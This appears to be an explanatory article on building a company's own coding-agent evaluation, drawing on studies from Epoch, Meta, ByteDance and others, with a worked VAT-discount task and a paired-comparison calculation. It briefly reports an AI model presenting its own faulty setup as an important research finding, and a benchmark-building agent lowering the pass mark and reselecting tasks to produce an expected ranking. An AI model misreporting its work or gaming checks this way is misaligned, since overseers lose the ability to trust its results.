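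In a better test, researchers would decide at random whether developers may use AI, on both new and existing code, and compare the time saved on each. Suppose AI cuts the time for a new feature from 100 minutes to 60, and for a change to an old system from 200 minutes to 160. It saves 40 minutes in both cases, but that is 40% of the time for the new feature and 20% for the change, so the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to compare minutes or percentages. They would also need far more tasks than a study of a single kind of code, because the comparison combines the uncertainty in both estimates.

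Developers who know the code would need to be compared with those who don't, because an average for "mature code" that mixes the two would be of little use to either group. All the developers in METR's first trial already knew their projects. An agent has less to offer a developer who knows where a change belongs than one who would spend a day finding the place. With the same agent and on the same service, an engineer who has just joined the start-up might save far more time than the one who set up the partner's connection.

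### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which includes coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. For each task, its staff list the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had each met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Most of that report was sound, but anyone who accepted it unrevised would have published a false result.

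*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

An index that covers many subjects can hide differences that matter for one kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version limited to software engineering benchmarks. The narrower index would be the better starting point for a company choosing a coding agent, though neither index exactly predicted the two models' tie on Epoch's October tasks.

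The tie could be partly chance, because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so one of them could be clearly better at such work. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average then describes the work models still can't do reliably, not everything Epoch's staff do. Much of that work isn't programming, so the results are also a weak guide to which model would do better on the billing service.

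## How to build an evaluation from one's own system

Epoch AI built its test from its own work, and the start-up can do the same by turning completed changes to the billing service into tasks. Each step of the procedure addresses a weakness found in other benchmarks.

| Step | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Sample recent completed changes by type | Public tasks may not resemble the company's work |
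| Restore the code and tools from before each change | Tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work |
| Write the request as staff would phrase it | Detailed instructions remove the need to discover requirements |
| Give the agent the access a new colleague would have | Tasks are impossible if the agent can't obtain a necessary fact |
| Grade behaviour, reuse, scope, design and a later change | A change can pass its tests and still be unacceptable |
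| Try known good and bad patches on the grader | Strict tests reject valid work, and weak tests accept faulty work |

### Choosing changes and restoring the code

A purely random sample would contain few of the rare changes that worry the start-up most. The start-up can instead sample equal numbers of each type of change and weight the results by each type's share of its work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of small fixes, 60% of new features and 30% of changes to tax or payments. If these types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the work, the agent's expected success rate is 69%, whereas the unweighted average is 60%. Shayanfar and colleagues also advise teams to compare the spread, novelty and centrality of benchmark tasks with those of their own completed changes.

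Restoring the old code can be difficult in a large company. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds a benchmark called Harvest from developers' sessions with a coding assistant. The code is in a monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects. Meta's code search tracks the latest version, and its compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, so the researchers can't simply go back to an old version. They start from the current code and reverse only the change that the agent has to make.

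Later edits often conflict with that reversal, so old tasks keep becoming unusable and Meta has to replace them. Fresh tasks are also less likely to be in a model's training data. But scores from March and September would then come from different sets of tasks, and could be compared directly only on the tasks that appear in both.

The start-up's repository is small enough that an old version can be restored in a container, but the container may need tools that the project's files don't list. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system developed with ByteDance that turns recorded sessions into tasks. SessionFarmer searches the sessions for these unlisted tools and found at least one for 179 of the 242 tasks in its public benchmark.

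### Writing the request and setting the agent's access

Harvest gives agents the developers' requests in their exact words. These requests use internal names without explaining them, refer to earlier changes by number, or ask the agent to copy an existing pattern throughout the code. Meta removes automated messages and requests that a language model classifies as impossible to check with tests. The model's classifications matched the researchers' joint judgement on 87 of 100 requests, about as often as the two researchers had agreed with each other (85%).

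Meta also drops any request that names the change containing the solution, because the agent could look up that change with internal tools. Even a tool that shows local edits could reveal the reversed change. The start-up should likewise remove later commits and discussions of the solution, while still giving the agent documents, logs and a test database.

Harvest covers only conversations in which the developer sent one message and the result was merged. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours clean, well-specified tasks. SessionFarmer covers longer work by grouping the sessions and commits that served one goal, then using a language model to combine the requirements into a single instruction. In 87.6% of its tasks, at least one requirement came from something the developer said after the opening message. On 34 tasks that took several sessions, instructions written from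 the opening message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for instructions written from the whole record.

An agent given only the opening message would therefore often face requirements it couldn't know about, while one given all the requirements in a single instruction would have none to discover. The start-up can keep the short request and put the other requirements where a new colleague would find them, in a document, an old ticket or a named engineer's answers. If no usable request survives, someone can write one, as *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) does by turning real commits into colloquial requests. A second person should check that the wording doesn't give away the solution.

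How much an agent has to infer may affect its score more than the size of the change does. On the Alibaba tasks that Liu and colleagues used, agents averaged 75.0 points out of 100 when they had to infer fewer than a quarter of the requirements, and 56.8 when they had to infer more than half. The number of changed lines or files was almost unrelated to the score. This is only an association across 43 tasks, but it is a reason to record which requirements each task's request leaves out.

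### Tests that fail for the right reason

A hidden test should fail before the change because the change is missing. At Meta, tests can also fail because a machine isn't ready. An early version of the REAP procedure ran each test once on the old code and accepted some tests that later passed even when an agent had changed nothing. The current version first has an agent discard tests unrelated to the changed code. It then runs each remaining test three times on the old code, treats the first two runs as warm-up, and keeps the test only if the third run fails for a reason other than a known infrastructure fault.

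These filters reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. The median task changes 39 lines and has one test that the agent must make pass. Five models, now superseded, resolved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about a point, which is less than the variation between runs. With so few tests per task, the scores are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would accept the changes.

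SessionFarmer has to write tests from scratch, because developers often leave none. To check the tests, it makes mutants, which are copies of the reference solution that each break one requirement. In one task, a server had to admit everybody if its list of permitted internet addresses was empty. One mutant also admitted everybody when the list contained only ranges of addresses. The first tests missed this because they included only lists that mixed ranges with single addresses. Across all tasks, the first tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants (21%), and SessionFarmer had to revise them.

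It also has another agent attempt the task without seeing the tests, then reviews whether the tests gave the right result. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks where this led to revisions. For patches by GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of correct patches that the tests rejected fell from 68% to 34%, but the share of incorrect patches they accepted rose from 8% to 24%. These figures are uncertain because a language model decided which patches were correct.

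ByteDance applied the method to an internal repository of about 473,000 lines and obtained 56 tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 15.5% to 20.8% of runs on these tasks, depending on the scaffold. Four of the original developers reviewed half of the tasks and accepted every instruction they judged. They did not review the tests. If the tests reject a third of correct patches, the true success rate could be noticeably higher.

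### Good and bad patches

Giving a grader obviously bad patches is an easy way to find out if it is broken. When Liu and colleagues did this with theirs, empty patches, unrelated edits and patches from other tasks all scored 0 out of 100, and patches with the right names but empty functions averaged 4. The accepted solutions averaged 98. Jarmak audited another benchmark with a fake agent that only repeated the instruction. Some graders gave the agent credit, and one gave it full marks because the grader checked for words that appeared in the instruction.

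Nearly correct patches test a grader better than obviously wrong ones. At Meta, a language model that compares an agent's patch with the merged one rejected all the empty and unrelated patches in one check. But depending on the group of teams, it accepted 8% to 28% of patches that contained only the first half of the files in a merged change.

### Requiring stronger models to win

That grader is part of a system described in *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, November 2026). An agent selects merged changes, turns them into a benchmark and runs models of supposedly known strength on it. It accepts the benchmark only if models in a higher tier beat those in a lower tier by at least five percentage points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. Otherwise it selects different changes, alters how it presents them or, as a last resort, adjusts the pass mark. A person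 reviews every benchmark the agent accepts.

Meta built benchmarks for five groups of teams in this way. Shahidi and colleagues then drew new tasks by the same rules and tested configurations that had not been used to build the benchmarks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5% (95% interval for the difference, 1.6 to 8.9 points). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high effort and 54.4% at low effort (95% interval for the difference, 2.2 to 10.2 points).

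Engineers also reviewed 30 tasks and rated six poor. They judged 40 of the grader's 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent for omitting details that weren't in the task description.

The acceptance rule assumes part of what a company wants to find out. If an older, cheaper model were better on the billing service, a benchmark that showed this would fail the rule, and the agent would keep looking for tasks that produced the expected order. For one group at Meta, the first benchmark repeatedly ranked the supposedly weakest model above a stronger one, and Meta rejected it. The replacement covered more repositories and left out that model, so nobody knows whether the surprising result was real. The later tests on new configurations only partly answer the objection, because success there also means that the newer model or the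 higher effort wins.

Selecting tasks this way also changes what the score measures. For another group, two models passed 70% and 68% of the first tasks, a smaller gap than the rule required. The agent then replaced 81 of the 96 tasks with larger changes. The new tasks separated the models better, but the pass rate no longer estimated success on that group's ordinary work.

Ranking models in the right order also doesn't prove that a grader works. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. It ranked all five pairs of models correctly and was rejected under the rules only because it passed almost every run.

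The start-up can still treat an unexpected ranking as a sign that the evaluation may be faulty. In one round at Meta, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model name was invalid, and the agent building the benchmark responded by lowering the pass mark. If a much weaker model scores highest on the billing service, the start-up should look for similar faults and keep the result if it finds none.

### The discount change as a complete task

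The request could read: "Customers want money off the whole invoice, for example £3. Please add this." The agent gets the code from before the change, the service's documents and a test database. It also needs a fair chance of learning about the partner's check, which nobody has written down. The start-up therefore adds a comment to the old version of `partner_export.py`, the file that sends invoices to the partner:

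> The partner recalculates VAT on each line we send and rounds it to the penny. It holds the payment if the sum differs from our total.

The request and the tax code don't mention the hidden requirement, but an agent that checks where the tax total goes will find the clue to it in this comment.

For the reconciliation test, the harness replaces the partner with a short program that does the same calculation. With £3.00 off three items at £10.33 each, the engineer's solution sends three lines of £9.33, and both sides calculate £5.61 of tax. Another valid solution might split the discount differently and send lines of £9.32, £9.33 and £9.34, on which both sides calculate £5.60. The test therefore compares the two totals instead of requiring £5.61.

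The lines must also add up to the discounted price. A discount of £1.00 on the same invoice leaves £29.99. An agent that takes a third of a pound off each line and then rounds gets three lines of £10.00, which add up to £30.00, a penny too much.

To check that the agent's code uses the in-house tax library, the harness temporarily makes the library's `round_line` function add a penny to every result. The tax on a three-line invoice should then rise by 3p. If it doesn't, the agent's code probably does its own rounding or calls the function only once.

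The limit on scope forbids changes to past invoices and to the format of the partner's file. A maximum number of lines would be easier to enforce but less fair. On two other benchmarks at Meta, agents working at higher effort wrote more patches that were larger than the reference, and they scored lower on scope. Shahidi and colleagues point out that such a penalty is unfair when the extra work is useful.

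The maintainer's rubric covers three things the tests can't check: whether the discount logic is in one place, whether the next developer could see why the discount is spread over the lines, and whether the code follows the service's conventions. The maintainer scores each one 0 for a fault that would block a merge, 1 for acceptable work and 2 for good work, the scale SessionFarmer uses.

In the follow-up change, a fresh session adds credit notes. A refund for one item on the discounted invoice has to match that item's original line, which in the engineer's version is £9.33 plus £1.87 of tax. If the agent's earlier code stored only the total discount, the new session would have to work out again how it was divided. The start-up should run this task twice, starting once from the agent's code and once from the engineer's, as Pan and colleagues did.

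Before testing any agent, the start-up should run five patches through the automatic checks:

| Patch | Discount works | Reconciles with the partner | Uses `round_line` on each line | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's solution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| The same, with the pennies divided differently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| No change | No | Only without a discount | Yes | Reject |
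| Tax calculated once per invoice | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| A private copy of the rounding function | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |

The added comment makes the task easier than the original situation. A second version could omit the comment and let the agent message the engineer. An agent that succeeds only with the comment can follow a written rule but doesn't ask for one when it's missing.

### Comparing two agents on 100 tasks

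Suppose the start-up has 100 such tasks, and agents A and B each attempt all of them once.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 40 | 20 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 |

A succeeds on 60% and B on 50%. The 70 tasks on which they have the same result don't favour either agent, so the difference comes from the other 30. If A alone succeeds on *b* tasks and B alone on *c*, out of *n*, then

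difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (20 − 10) / 100 = 10 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(30 − 1) / 100 = 5.4 points

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 5.4, or −0.6 to 20.6 points, which just includes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the 30 tasks where the agents' results differed, gives a similar answer. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time. Treating the two scores as coming from different tasks would raise the standard error from 5.4 to 7.0 points.

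This result does not show that the agents are equal. If they cost the same, the start-up should choose A. If A costs twice as much as B, the start-up may want more evidence. With about 230 tasks, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

Some of the 30 differences will be due to luck. When Lu and colleagues ran the same configuration three times on each public task, the results were mixed in 22.8% of cases. Jarmak gives an example from CodeProbe, a tool for building tasks from merged pull requests, in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks (on a scale from 0 to 1) and by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs of each, the lead on that task had disappeared and the overall lead was 0.0035. If the start-up repeats runs, it should average each agent's results on a task before taking the difference, because 300 runs of each agent still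 cover only 100 tasks.

Both agents must also get the same task. Jarmak had to treat the pairing in one planned experiment as invalid because one configuration changed the repository before work began.

### Cost, confidentiality and repeated use

SessionFarmer used an average of 18.2 million input tokens and 106 minutes of computing time per finished public task, counting failed candidates, while each FrontierCode task took 40 or more hours of human work. At Meta, one round of Benchmark Factory takes about 480 agent runs, and one of the five benchmarks needed five rounds. The start-up could automate most tasks and save its engineers' time for a few like the discount change, where an automated system would have no information about the partner.

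Recorded requests may contain customer data, passwords or details of security incidents, and employees may have written them without expecting anybody to reuse them. Jarmak recommends getting explicit permission to collect them, limiting how long they are kept and recording who has seen each task. Removing sensitive details can also remove what made a task hard. If the agent runs on an outside company's servers, that company also receives the code, so the contract should forbid it from training models on the code.

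*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* objects to closed benchmarks from companies that sell agents, because outsiders can't rule out that the tasks favour the seller's own product. A company that builds a benchmark only to decide which agent to use has less reason to favour a particular one.

Engineers at Alibaba adjusted their scaffold over three releases in response to the failures Liu and colleagues had found, and its average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0. They measured the gain on the same 43 tasks, so part of it may not carry over to new work. Over the same months, the median share of the agent's code that developers adopted rose from 65% to 86%, but there was no comparison group. Jarmak advises setting some tasks aside before tuning begins, recording every use of them, and replacing them once developers have learned from the agent's failures on them.

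### Why another company may get different results

GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate varied by 1.2 points across three scaffolds on SessionFarmer's public tasks and by 5.3 points on ByteDance's internal ones. A language model judged the quality of patches that had passed the tests and rejected 2.1% of them on the public tasks and 12.6% on the internal ones. The internal results come from one model and only 56 tasks, so these differences are rough estimates.

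A finding from one company can also depend on its tools. Context files raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Harvest by 6.4 points in a basic scaffold, but they didn't help in one with about three times as many tools. A company that copied Meta's context files without knowing which scaffold they had helped in might gain nothing.

Differences between repositories may affect agents more than people. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that the variance between repositories in pull request resolution time was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people working in the same repositories. This finding concerns speed, not correctness, but it is another reason for the start-up to borrow another company's evaluation method rather than its ranking of agents.
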